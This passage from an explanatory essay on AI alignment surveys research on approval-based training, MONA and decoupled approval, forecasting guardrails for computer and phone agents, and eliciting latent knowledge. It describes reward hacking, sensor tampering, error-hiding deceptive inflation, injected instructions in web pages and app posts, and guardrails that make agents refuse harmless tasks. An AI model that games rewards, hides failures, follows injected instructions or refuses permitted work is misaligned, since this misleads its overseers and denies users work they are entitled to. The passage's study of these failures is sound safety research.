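The reply covers the crude case well but not subtler errors. Ryan Carey, another commenter, described how an AI could find such errors. An approximate model of approval may be good enough if the AI picks actions at random from the sort of things people do, but if it searches for the action with the highest predicted approval, it may find a strange one that the model rates far too highly. Alex Turner later criticized approval-directed agents more broadly for searching in this way. Christiano himself mentions a related danger for AIs that learn from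 real ratings. They have an incentive to find actions whose mere description distorts the judgement of whoever reads it, so an action could do damage before anyone carried it out.

### Separating the action from the feedback

An AI that learns from approval can also cheat by interfering with the ratings. For example, a personal assistant trained on its user's satisfaction might gradually turn the user into someone who gives high ratings. Most work on this problem concerns reinforcement learning, in which an AI tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more frequent. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposed an early remedy.

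Suppose an assistant can either do its task, which the user would rate 1, or press a button, which the user would rate 0 but which adds 10 to the next rating. If each rating is for the action the assistant has just taken, it gets 1 for doing the task and 0 + 10 = 10 for pressing the button, so training teaches it to press the button.

In decoupled approval, the AI draws two actions independently from its current policy (its rule for choosing actions). It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other. Training then uses the rating to adjust how often the AI picks the rated action. If the assistant chooses the task and the button equally often, the button adds an average of 5 to every rating, whichever action is rated. The task's rating then averages 1 + 5 = 6 and the button's averages 0 + 5 = 5. The gap of 1 is the same as in the user's honest ratings, so training favours the task.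 Pressing the button still inflates the ratings, but this no longer makes the assistant more likely to press it.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples. The world stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback ever differed from its true value by more than a fixed amount.

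| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from switching to approval. In these tests, approval already accounted for an action's later effects, so the agent learned only from the approval of each action and had no reason to set up chances to tamper later. It still moved the blocks when it came across them. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from it. The detector failed because the agent learned to avoid setting it off by moving the blocks a little at a time.

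The mathematical guarantee assumes that tampering changes the ratings of all actions by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real situations, since an action might raise its own ratings more than those of other actions. For example, an assistant might flatter its user into valuing flattery. In the experiment, the approval came from a program trained on the true rewards. Human overseers would find the job harder because they would have to rate actions without seeing the results.

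### MONA, step by step

In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied the same short-sighted training to agents built on language models. They wanted to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, using a scheme that needs at least two steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely if it leads to a high total reward:

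reward now + γ × (next reward) + γ² × (the reward after that) + …

where γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. This is how an AI can learn an early step that only pays off much later. MONA replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

Training goes like this:

1. The agent takes an action.
2. It gets any reward that the action earns immediately.
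3. The overseer estimates how much the action helps with the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to.
4. Training adjusts the agent using only the sum of these two numbers. What happens later has no effect on the score of this action.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer gives thorough tests 1.0, and the program then passes 60% of them. Trivial tests get 0.9, and the program passes all of them. Ordinary training with γ = 1 adds the overseer's score to the fraction of tests passed, so trivial tests score higher, at 1.9 against 1.6. MONA counts only the overseer's score when it trains the test-writing step, so thorough tests score higher, at 1.0 against 0.9. The overseer doesn't need to know that the trivial tests are part of a scheme, as long as they look slightly worse.

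The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step. For example, MONA does nothing to prevent flattery in a chatbot's answer, because flattering someone takes only one step.

### Results in three environments

The coding experiment worked much like this example. An AI based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model graded whether the tests were correct, but it wasn't told to check whether they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically repeated one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less training reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues saw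 this pattern across ten training runs with each method.

In the loan test, the agent summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected the applicant from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while income and expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

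The MONA agent got roughly this score. The agent with ordinary training scored higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. That agent's performance dropped sharply when the team changed only the nationality in an application. It had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones with the same finances, and then to use the tone of its description to make the decision.

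In the third environment, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a small grid. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box falling in. The designers wanted one box in the hole, but the agent earned a point for each box. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed in both. With MONA and an accurate forecast from the overseer, the agent pushed in only one. In another run, MONA also retrained an agent that initially blocked the camera every time.

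The evidence has some weak points. In one loan experiment, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality. The results hardly changed, so the approval signal mattered little there. Filan also asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests anyway, since the grader was only supposed to check correctness. Lindner thought the grader probably gave thorough tests higher scores without being instructed to, and said the team hadn't tried a grader that scored only correctness. In a fourth environment, a series of auctions, ordinary training didn't produce the stable collusion the team expected, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

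### When approval depends on results

Another loan experiment bears directly on the choice between the two designs. Instead of basing approval on the summary itself, the team had a second model, which was not being trained, make the loan decision from the summary, and used that decision's score as the approval. Reward hacking came back, as the agent learned to write summaries whose tone pushed the second model towards the decision that nationality predicted.

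Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences, and they rank possible sources of approval accordingly. An overseer's own prediction of how useful an action will be is among the safer sources. Having the AI play out its whole plan in an accurate simulator and basing approval on the results loses most of MONA's benefits. If approval is based on the results of carrying out the plan in the real world, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning again.

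The five-step procedure belongs near the simulator on this scale, because it predicts the results of the AI's own plan and judges them. That is a good reason not to train an AI to maximise predicted outcome judgements, but the loan result is weaker evidence against using those predictions to reject plans. The experiment scored only whether the decision matched a biased label, and nobody judged the wider outcome. Many people would presumably dislike a lender that turns applicants away for being English, so a summary that revealed this could have led to the plan's rejection.

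### The price of plans that people can follow

MONA prevents brilliant plans that people don't understand, along with harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with move 37 of the second game that AlphaGo, a Go program, played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. The team thinks such a move would be difficult or impossible for an agent trained with MONA to learn.

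Filan, who follows computer Go, thought this example was less damaging than it sounds. Lee and the commentators hadn't expected the move, but took it seriously once they saw it. Lindner agreed that a group of experts debating it might have approved. He often recognises good research proposals that he wouldn't have thought of himself, so he expects AIs trained on approval to do better than their overseers. Mathematically, MONA would find the best possible plan if the overseer's forecasts were perfect, and with an expert's forecasts it would score at least as well as that expert.

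How much is lost also depends on what counts as one step. An overseer might approve an hour of an AI's research at a time, or a whole day. Longer steps leave more room for original plans but also for reward hacking within a step. Lindner would choose the longest step in which the AI couldn't do catastrophic or irreversible harm.

The three environments don't show how large the drawback would be in practice. In June 2025, Lindner said that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them, and that nobody would build a coding agent the way the team had in the experiment. The team doesn't recommend MONA for current systems because they expect developers to catch and fix most reward hacking in those systems. They developed the method for AIs whose schemes people could no longer detect.

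### Approval and outcome judgement compared

A developer could let a plan go ahead only if an overseer approves its steps and few people would dislike the predicted outcome. This would reject some plans that reach a good result by bad means, and some that look reasonable but end badly. It would also reject every good plan that the overseer couldn't understand.

| | Action approval | Outcome judgement |
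|---|---|---|
| What the judge must know | what the AI knows about the action and its likely effects | how good or bad the described end state would be; the world model makes the forecast |
| What the AI is rewarded for | steps that people expect to turn out well | end states that people would rate highly or, if the system only rejects plans, would not widely dislike |
| Surprising but good plans | lost, unless someone can see their merit in advance | can pass if the forecast shows a good result, even if nobody understands the plan |
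| Typical failure | the overseer misses a harmful effect, or the AI makes a bad step look good | the summary omits a harm, or hides a bad route to an attractive result |

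## Predicting what a plan will lead to

If the world model's forecast is wrong, even a perfect prediction of people's judgements is about a future that won't happen.

In its simplest form, a world model predicts the next state from the current state and a proposed action. For the flooded town, the state might be the river level, the rainfall and the position of each floodgate. The action might be opening one gate, and the model would predict the river level an hour later. For an AI agent that operates a computer, the state is usually a description of the screen, and the action is a click or a command.

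A plan with several steps needs a longer forecast. The usual method is to chain predictions, feeding each predicted state back into the model along with the next action. If x₀ is the present state, W the world model and a₁, a₂, … the actions in the plan, then

x₁ = W(x₀, a₁), x₂ = W(x₁, a₂), x₃ = W(x₂, a₃), …

Only x₀ is observed. Every later state depends on earlier predictions, so a mistake at one step can make all later predictions wrong.

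### How errors grow over many steps

Suppose the model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and mistakes at different steps are independent. The chance that all ten steps of a forecast are correct is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Over fifty steps, it is about 8%. For all ten steps to be correct 95% of the time, the model would have to predict each step correctly about 99.5% of the time.

This arithmetic treats every prediction as simply right or wrong. A forecast of a river level can also be slightly off, and then it matters whether the next step magnifies the error or shrinks it. Say each step adds an error of at most ε and multiplies the error already present by at most L. After H steps, the error is at most

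ε × (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1))

If L is above 1, this limit grows roughly in proportion to L^H, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. With ε = 1 cm and L = 1.2, the forecast river level could be off by up to 26 cm after ten steps. With L = 0.8, perhaps because the river tends to return to its usual level, the error stays below 5 cm.

Prediction errors can grow or shrink as a forecast extends further ahead. *SmallWorlds* (2025) compared world models in simple simulated environments, and one model's error grew exponentially with the length of the forecast. But when the task was to predict a spinning object, errors shrank over time, probably because the object came to rest.

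### Accuracy in simulated homes, shops and companies

Language models can predict a single step very accurately if the world is small and they have trained on it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the next state exactly. After training on recorded runs, a small language model got 99.9% of predictions right in a simulated household but only 79% on a simulated shopping site. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model that saw only three examples, got 77% and 57%.

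The team also let agents work through whole tasks inside the trained world model, then replayed the same actions in the original environment. In the household environment, the replayed actions succeeded 96% as often as those of agents that had worked in the original environment from the start. On the shopping site, the figure was lower, at 67%, mainly because the site's search results were varied.

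A business is even harder to predict. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (Wang, Gao et al., 2026) tested how well models could predict a simulated company's cash, subscribers, business customers' seats and unresolved issues after a given series of decisions. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7 out of 100 one step ahead and 69.5 ten steps ahead. Repeating the latest known figures scored 90.1 and 59.2, so GPT-5.2's one-step score was high mostly because little changes in one step.

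Chaining accounts for some of the decline. A model that Wang and colleagues trained to chain its predictions fell from 92.5 at one step to 70.3 at ten. A version that read all ten actions and predicted the end state directly did worse at one step but reached 74.8 at ten. The team's own method did best, at 81.7. In that method, the model lists the changes each action would cause in one pass, and an ordinary program then applies them to the starting state.

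To see how a mistake spreads, the team added a false fact to the starting state, a loss of $5,000 a week that wasn't happening. This lowered a chained model's score by 11.1 points on average and the new method's by only 1.7. Developers can also train several world models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reviews several such remedies and concludes that none eliminates the problem.

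A forecaster can also score well even if its forecasts depend too little on the plan. Wang and colleagues tested this with three possible futures for one company, including aggressive growth and cost cutting. They checked whether each forecast was closer to the result of its own decisions than to the results of the others, and compared the forecasts with those of a model that wasn't given the decisions. Only the new method did significantly better than that model, by a small margin, while two standard methods did slightly worse. A forecaster with this fault might predict much the same future for the town whether it raised the river wall or emptied the low-lying district. Judges would then rate the two plans alike, however well the system predicted their judgements.

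### SafePred: checking an action before the agent takes it

*SafePred* avoids chaining altogether. Its guardrail targets actions that look harmless when the agent takes them but cause problems later. For example, an agent that needs a newer version of Python to run a project might upgrade the operating system's own copy. The project then runs, but other software that depended on the old version breaks, and repairing it may mean reinstalling the system.

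The world model is a language model. Before each action, it receives a text description of the screen, the proposed action, the user's task, the agent's current plan, up to seven recent steps and a list of safety rules that another language model extracted from policy documents. It then writes a short-term forecast of how the screen will change and a long-term forecast of whether the action will advance the task, create an obstacle, do something irreversible or lead away from what the user wanted. The long-term forecast skips the intermediate screens.

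The model then lists the rules that these consequences would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. An action that scores at or below the threshold goes ahead. If no proposed action passes, the agent gets an explanation of the risk, revises its plan and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts. In one case, the world model predicted that an agent would type a placeholder password into an administrator prompt, which could have left the password in logs or scripts. After the warning, the agent stopped at the prompt and waited for a person to type the password.

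The tests used GPT-4o as the agent. OS-Harm covers misbehaviour and malicious instructions in desktop programs, and WASP covers malicious instructions hidden in web pages. HarmonyGuard, the main competing method, checks only the current action against the safety rules.

| Guardrail | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: finished the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: finished the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
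| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety prompt | 95.0% | 16.0% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| Safety rules in the prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These are good results, but they provide little evidence about foresight over long periods. The biggest improvement is on WASP, where the team classed every attack as a short-term risk. Only 44 of the OS-Harm tasks carried a long-term risk, and the agent followed the rules in 41 of them with no guardrail. With the predictive guardrail, it followed them in all 44. It also did so with a general safety prompt, but then finished only one task.

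The paper reports that the guarded agent finished 35% of the long-term tasks, but it looks like this number was mistakenly copied from the overall figure. The paper's other results imply that the agent finished 11 of the 44 tasks, compared with 10 without a guardrail. The long-term forecast seems to have helped a little, since compliance on these tasks fell back to 93% when the team removed the forecast.

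In a separate test, guardrails labelled individual steps as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time and HarmonyGuard 89.5%, so looking ahead added about one percentage point. SafePred's world model made an OS-Harm task take about three times as long as with no guardrail, though HarmonyGuard was just as slow. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes another predictive guardrail, warns that forecasting with a language model can require a lot of computation for every action.

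### SeerGuard: refusing risky actions on a phone

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar guardrail for agents that operate phones. The guardrail first refuses openly malicious requests. Then, before each tap or swipe, a world model uses a screenshot and the proposed action to describe the next screen in words, and labels the action safe or unsafe. An unsafe label ends the task, so the agent gets no chance to revise.

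Most of the protection came from checking actions, because most dangerous tasks start with an innocent request. In one task, the user asks the agent to open a photo app, where a post contains an instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares. SeerGuard blocked the purchase, while the same base model without the team's training labelled the step safe.

Yu and colleagues tested three agents on 150 risky tasks and 100 harmless ones. The rates below, first without SeerGuard and then with it, follow from the weighted averages they report for the agents' completion and refusal rates.

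| Agent | Risky tasks completed | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 37% → 13% | 92% → 65% | 1% → 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% → 16% | 93% → 69% | 0% → 26% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43% → 13% | 42% → 34% | 0% → 17% |

The guardrail prevented about two-thirds of the risky completions but also made the agents much less useful. The team didn't test the guardrail with only the forecast removed, so it isn't clear how much of the protection came from prediction.

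The forecasts were decent but not reliable. On yes-or-no questions about the next screen, where guessing would score about 50%, SeerGuard's model got 76.2% right and people got 83.2%. Better forecasts didn't guarantee better safety judgements. When SeerGuard's base model was trained only to predict screens, it got slightly better at predicting them but worse at detecting risky behaviour.

### When the forecast is only advice

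Zhao and colleagues separately examined how such a guardrail's forecast enters the agent's decision, whether the forecast is right, and whether a correct forecast changes what the agent does. Their scores for the office tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, show how much difference advice and blocking made.

| Agent | Safety, no forecast | Safety, advice | Safety, blocking | Completion, no forecast | Completion, blocking |
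|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

Blocking used more than six times as much text per task as working without forecasts. With blocking, Gemini completed 33% of simulated household tasks with confirmed safety, up from 20%. GLM's share fell from 28% to 21%, and the shares for the other two models barely changed.

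Some of these differences may be noise. When forecasts were optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for one in the household, yet its safe completion rate was 22%, down from 27.5% in the runs without forecasts. Qwen's safety score on office tasks also varied by about two points between sets of runs without forecasts. The small losses from advice are therefore weak evidence that advice does harm, but the gains from blocking for Qwen and GLM are too large to dismiss as noise.

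Advice often failed because the agents didn't ask for it. They consulted the forecaster in 25% to 47% of office tasks and in at most 16% of household tasks. After consulting it in an office task, they usually changed their next action, but at most 20% of the recorded changes turned an unsafe action into a safe one. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) also found that agents were reluctant to run simulations, and that larger or more capable models were more reluctant. Agents that did run a simulation sometimes overrode it with overconfident reasoning.

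### Forecasts that miss the danger

To measure the forecasts separately, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models the beginnings of recorded tasks and asked whether the current action, or one up to five actions later, would break a safety rule. Many models had high overall accuracy but missed a large share of the violations. This happens easily when violations are rare. If 10 actions in 100 break a rule and a model flags only two of them, with no false alarms, it is 92% accurate but misses 80% of the violations.

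Several models caught a much smaller share of violations beyond the current action, even where overall accuracy held steady. This test was harder in one way than forecasting a plan, because the models had to predict the agent's later actions as well as their effects. In the five-step procedure, the plan already lists the actions.

A forecast that wrongly predicts no risk can also do damage. In one office task, an agent drafted a compliance report and asked for a forecast before filing it, because filing would be irreversible. The forecaster gave a risk of zero, the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a breach of an access rule.

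### Correct forecasts that don't change the decision

Some of the safety gains from blocking had little to do with the content of the forecasts. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanations that Qwen received with unrelated text, its safety score rose from 85.1 to 88.6 and its completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The guardrail kept the forecaster's original verdict on whether each action was risky, so this test removed only the reasons. When the team also reversed the verdicts, safety rose to 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. An agent that completes almost no tasks breaks few rules, so a safety score means little without a completion score.

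The team also ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the guardrail the actual result instead of a forecast. Gemini's safety score rose from 72.2 to 82.4, but Qwen's and GLM's each fell by less than a point. Accurate knowledge of one action's effects didn't prevent violations later in the task. The five-step procedure tries to avoid this problem by judging the outcome of the whole plan, but that requires longer forecasts, which world models are worst at.

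A correct warning can fail to prevent an unsafe action, as one household task shows. An agent was about to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action with an instruction to switch the strip off first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. The new forecast still included the live strip but put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured, and failed both the safety check and the task.

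### Written rules and people's judgements

These guardrails check forecasts against written rules or fixed categories of risk, so their verdicts can differ widely from people's judgements. In one example, Yu and colleagues class pressing the checkout button in a shopping app as unsafe because it spends money without authorisation, even though the user had asked the agent to buy a white T-shirt. Few people would object to that purchase, so a judgement model would probably allow it.

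The forecasts also cover far less than a town's plan would need. They predict the next screen or a handful of actions, or give a short comment on how the task will go. They mostly describe what the screen would show, so they could miss harm that doesn't appear on it. A forecast for raising the river wall would have to cover decades of floods and building decisions, and the town would have to decide before anyone could check most of it.

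Written rules can also narrow the forecast itself. SafePred's world model takes the safety rules as input and is designed to predict consequences that matter for those rules and for the task. If the town's rules mentioned only houses inside its boundary, such a model might not predict that the new wall would flood farms upstream.

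## Why an outcome is too large to check in full

Suppose the world model forecast the outcome of plan A perfectly, including the farms upstream and every house people will build behind the wall in the next thirty years. People checking the forecast could still miss something terrible, because it would contain far more facts than anyone could read. The judges would never learn some facts, because nobody would be measuring the water upstream, and they might have no concept for others. A better summary would help with only some of these problems.

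### Reading 20 facts out of 1,000

Suppose plan A's outcome consists of 1,000 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the school stays dry, and exactly one of them is terrible. A judge who reads 20 facts at random has a 2% chance of finding the terrible one. To have a 95% chance, she would have to read 950. A real outcome would involve many more than 1,000 facts.

Widespread harm is much easier to find. If 50 of the facts are terrible, the chance that she misses all of them is

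(950 ÷ 1,000) × (949 ÷ 999) × … × (931 ÷ 981) ≈ 0.355

so she meets at least one about 65% of the time. Reading 57 facts would raise this to 95%. Random reading is therefore a decent check for plans that are bad in many ways and a very poor one for plans with a single disastrous flaw.

This assumes that nobody is steering the choice of facts. If whoever picks them wants to hide the bad ones, the judge's chance of seeing one falls to zero, since 950 harmless facts are available and the picker needs only 20. This would work even if 980 of the 1,000 facts were terrible. Even without malice, a system that learned to choose whichever facts raised a plan's rating would leave out the terrible ones. The researcher Stuart Armstrong has raised a similar worry about futures selected to pass inspection.

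Some harms don't appear in any single fact. Suppose the town's clinic moves to the far bank, and the bridge closes whenever the river is high. Each fact looks harmless, but together they mean that nobody can reach a doctor during a flood. Someone who reads 20 of the 1,000 facts at random has about a 1 in 2,600 chance of seeing both. Sharing the work doesn't help much. Fifty people could cover the whole list by reading 20 different facts each, but if they divided it at random, the two facts would go to different readers 98% of the time.

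Unlike a person, a judgement model could process all 1,000 facts at once. But it would be predicting how people would react to a list that no one had ever read, so nobody could compare its prediction with a real answer.

### When the judge sees only part of what happened

Even patient readers can't judge what they never see. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when an AI learns from the preferences of people who can't see everything they are judging. They studied the usual way of training chatbots, in which people compare examples of an AI's behaviour and training favours the kind they prefer.

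In their model, a person who sees only part of what happened fills in the rest with a guess. Let s stand for what the person sees and o for what might really have happened. If G(o) is the true value of o to that person, the value they perceive is

A(s) = Σ B(o given s) × G(o)

where B(o given s) is the probability they give to o after seeing s. Training then favours behaviour with a high A, whatever its G.

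Two things can go wrong. In **deceptive inflation**, the AI makes people overestimate its results more than they would if it behaved in the best way, which makes it look better. In **overjustification**, the AI keeps people from underestimating its results, but doing so makes those results worse. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends all of their weekly hour with their adviser going through last week's work in detail. The adviser ends up better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

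In one example, an AI installs software while the user sees only a log. It first installs some drivers, which is worth 1 to the user. It can then stop or try to install a second package. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the AI hides the failure by suppressing error messages. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the user can't tell whether the AI stopped or hid a failure.

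Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a user who sees a silent log thinks there's a 50% chance that the AI is hiding a failure. An honest failure has a total value of 1 − 5 = −4, and the user sees it as −4. A hidden failure has a total value of −5, but the user sees a silent log and averages 1 and −5 to get −2, so the AI looks better when it hides its failures. The table gives the average value of each policy in this case and in a second case where the installation rarely works and the user is very suspicious.

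| After installing the drivers, the AI… | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| tries, and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| tries, and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, training selects the AI that hides errors, which is deceptive inflation. In the second, stopping is best but looks terrible to the user, who suspects a cover-up. Training therefore selects the AI that makes a nearly hopeless attempt and logs the failure to prove that it has nothing to hide. This is overjustification, and it leaves the user 3.5 worse off.

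In the first case, the AI behaves correctly if the user's suspicion exceeds 83%. But if the chance of success is above zero but below one in three, no level of suspicion produces the right behaviour. The AI either hides errors from a trusting user or makes pointless attempts for a suspicious one.

Lang and colleagues also proved a general result for settings where what happened fully determines what people see. If no behaviour is both truly the best and among the best-looking, then the AI that training selects shows at least one of the two failures. The proof assumes people are fairly rational and choose more reliably when they perceive a bigger difference. The team considers this assumption optimistic and expects problems in practice to be at least as bad.

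In the five-step procedure, people's ratings of a summary also depend on A, so a perfectly accurate judgement model would predict A. If the summary of plan A doesn't mention the farms upstream, trusting residents may assume that the farms are fine, and a bad plan passes. A good plan may be rejected because suspicious residents assume the worst. If the AI can revise a rejected plan and resubmit it, it might spend a third of the flood budget on tours and weekly reports to win over the suspicious residents.

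### Working out what the judge believed

One possible remedy is to model the judge's mistaken beliefs and correct for them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with a 2017 experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that modeled their belief that the hand had grasped the ball could infer that people like grasping, rather than hands in front of balls.

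Lang and Forré assume that people judge by features, such as whether a piece of code works or has a security hole. A person's rating is the sum of the values they place on the features they believe are present. Suppose a reviewer rates some working code at 5 because she doesn't notice its security hole. She notices the hole in another working program and rates that one at −3. The hole must be worth −8 to her, so the first program's true value to her is also −3. The system can work this out even though she never corrects her mistake.

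This only works if the system knows what the reviewer believed about each program and if her perceptions were varied enough, a condition Lang and Forré call completeness. Roughly, she must have thought she saw enough combinations of features that adding and subtracting them can produce every combination that could really occur. If she had never noticed a security hole in any program, her ratings would be consistent with any value she might place on one, and a system that learned from her ratings might conclude that she likes security holes.

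Knowing exactly what people believe is unrealistic, so the paper relaxes that condition. An approximate model is good enough if it is complete and can represent every set of values and ratings that the true one could. A more flexible model is more likely to meet the second requirement, but it leaves at least as much ambiguity about what people value, so it may need more varied examples to be complete. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from large pre-trained AI systems, but their paper is theoretical.

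The 2024 paper included a small test with simulated users. Ordinary training produced the wrong behaviour in all four versions of the software task. Training that took the user's beliefs into account produced the right behaviour in three, though the team attributed one of those successes to luck. It failed in the first case in the table, where the AI kept hiding errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI was ready to suppress an error, so the user's choices couldn't show how much she valued each kind of success. The team also proved that where no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about people's beliefs cause only small mistakes about their values.

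For a town, the system would need a separate model of each group's beliefs. A farmer who reads a summary that doesn't mention his fields may fear they will be ruined, while someone who lives behind the wall may not think about the fields at all.

### The diamond behind the camera

A judge can also have all the evidence and be unable to interpret it. Lang and Forré point out that a reader can see every line of a mathematical proof and still have no idea whether it's correct. An AI might understand the proof, so one solution is to ask the AI.

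In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why an outcome is hard to check in full, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted video would get a good rating. This is close to the five-step procedure, except that it picks the best-rated plan instead of rejecting bad ones.

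Suppose that under some plan a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, so that the diamond still appears to be there. The predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show, and people would rate the video highly. But to make that forecast, the predictor probably had to represent the theft and the screen somewhere in its calculations. Extracting such facts from the predictor is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

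More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors. But a sufficiently capable AI might find a plan that fools all of them, and the researchers consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

The "camera" can be any record of the world. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out that a language model learns to predict text that people collected from the internet, so that text is its camera. If the town asks such a model what happens after it builds the wall, the model may predict what people will write about the wall, which would leave out any harm that nobody writes about. Hubinger and colleagues think these predictors have safe uses, but agree that using one to choose plans would probably require some access to its latent knowledge.

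The obvious approach is to train a "reporter", an extra part of the model that answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. People can train it on simple cases where they know what happened and hope that its answers stay honest in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result from this training. A **direct translator** translates the predictor's internal representation of what happened into human terms. A **human simulator** predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple cases people believe the truth, so the two give the same answers and training doesn't favor either one. With the thief's screen in place, only the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone. If people get any of the training answers wrong, the human simulator fits their answers better.

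Everybody knows what a missing diamond is, so this example involves a hidden fact more than a missing concept. Translation gets harder when the AI and the judge divide up the world differently. The predictor might represent what is at each point in space, while a person thinks "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". Converting between these is easy, but *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes a gap between the understanding that training can build and the understanding that people could reach through science with similar computing resources. If the AI used an idea that people could not reach this way, nobody would know what a correct translation looked like. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center calls learning to map between the AI's and the person's models of the world the core difficulty.

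### Progress on getting AIs to report what they know

In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards solving the problem or understanding clearly why it was hard. More than four years later, researchers have made more progress on understanding why it is hard than on solving it.

One strategy in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of imagined worlds with identical camera images, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by reacting to an irrelevant difference between the worlds.

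*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) addresses a narrower problem, in which an AI interferes with the sensors themselves. If a camera and a scale both indicate that the diamond is there, the cause might be the diamond or tampering with both sensors, and a detector might learn to tell these causes apart inside the model. This requires more than one yes-or-no reading, though a single video contains enough detail. The paper suggests that tampering may be notably easier to detect, but describes this view as quite speculative.

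The strongest negative result is from Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), who proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on an AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even if all the feedback is correct. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. Suppose people mark its answers against the same reports. An honest AI and one that predicts which answers people will mark correct could then behave identically throughout training. If the station's wind gauge later jammed at zero, an honest AI that knew this would estimate the wind from the other readings, while the AI that predicts people's marks would answer "no wind".

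The theorem rules out a method guaranteed to produce an honest AI, so a method that did so nine times in ten wouldn't contradict it. It also doesn't apply to methods that examine an AI's internal calculations. It assumes that the AI and its developers share one list of variables and never lack a concept, which makes the problem easier in one respect than it really is.

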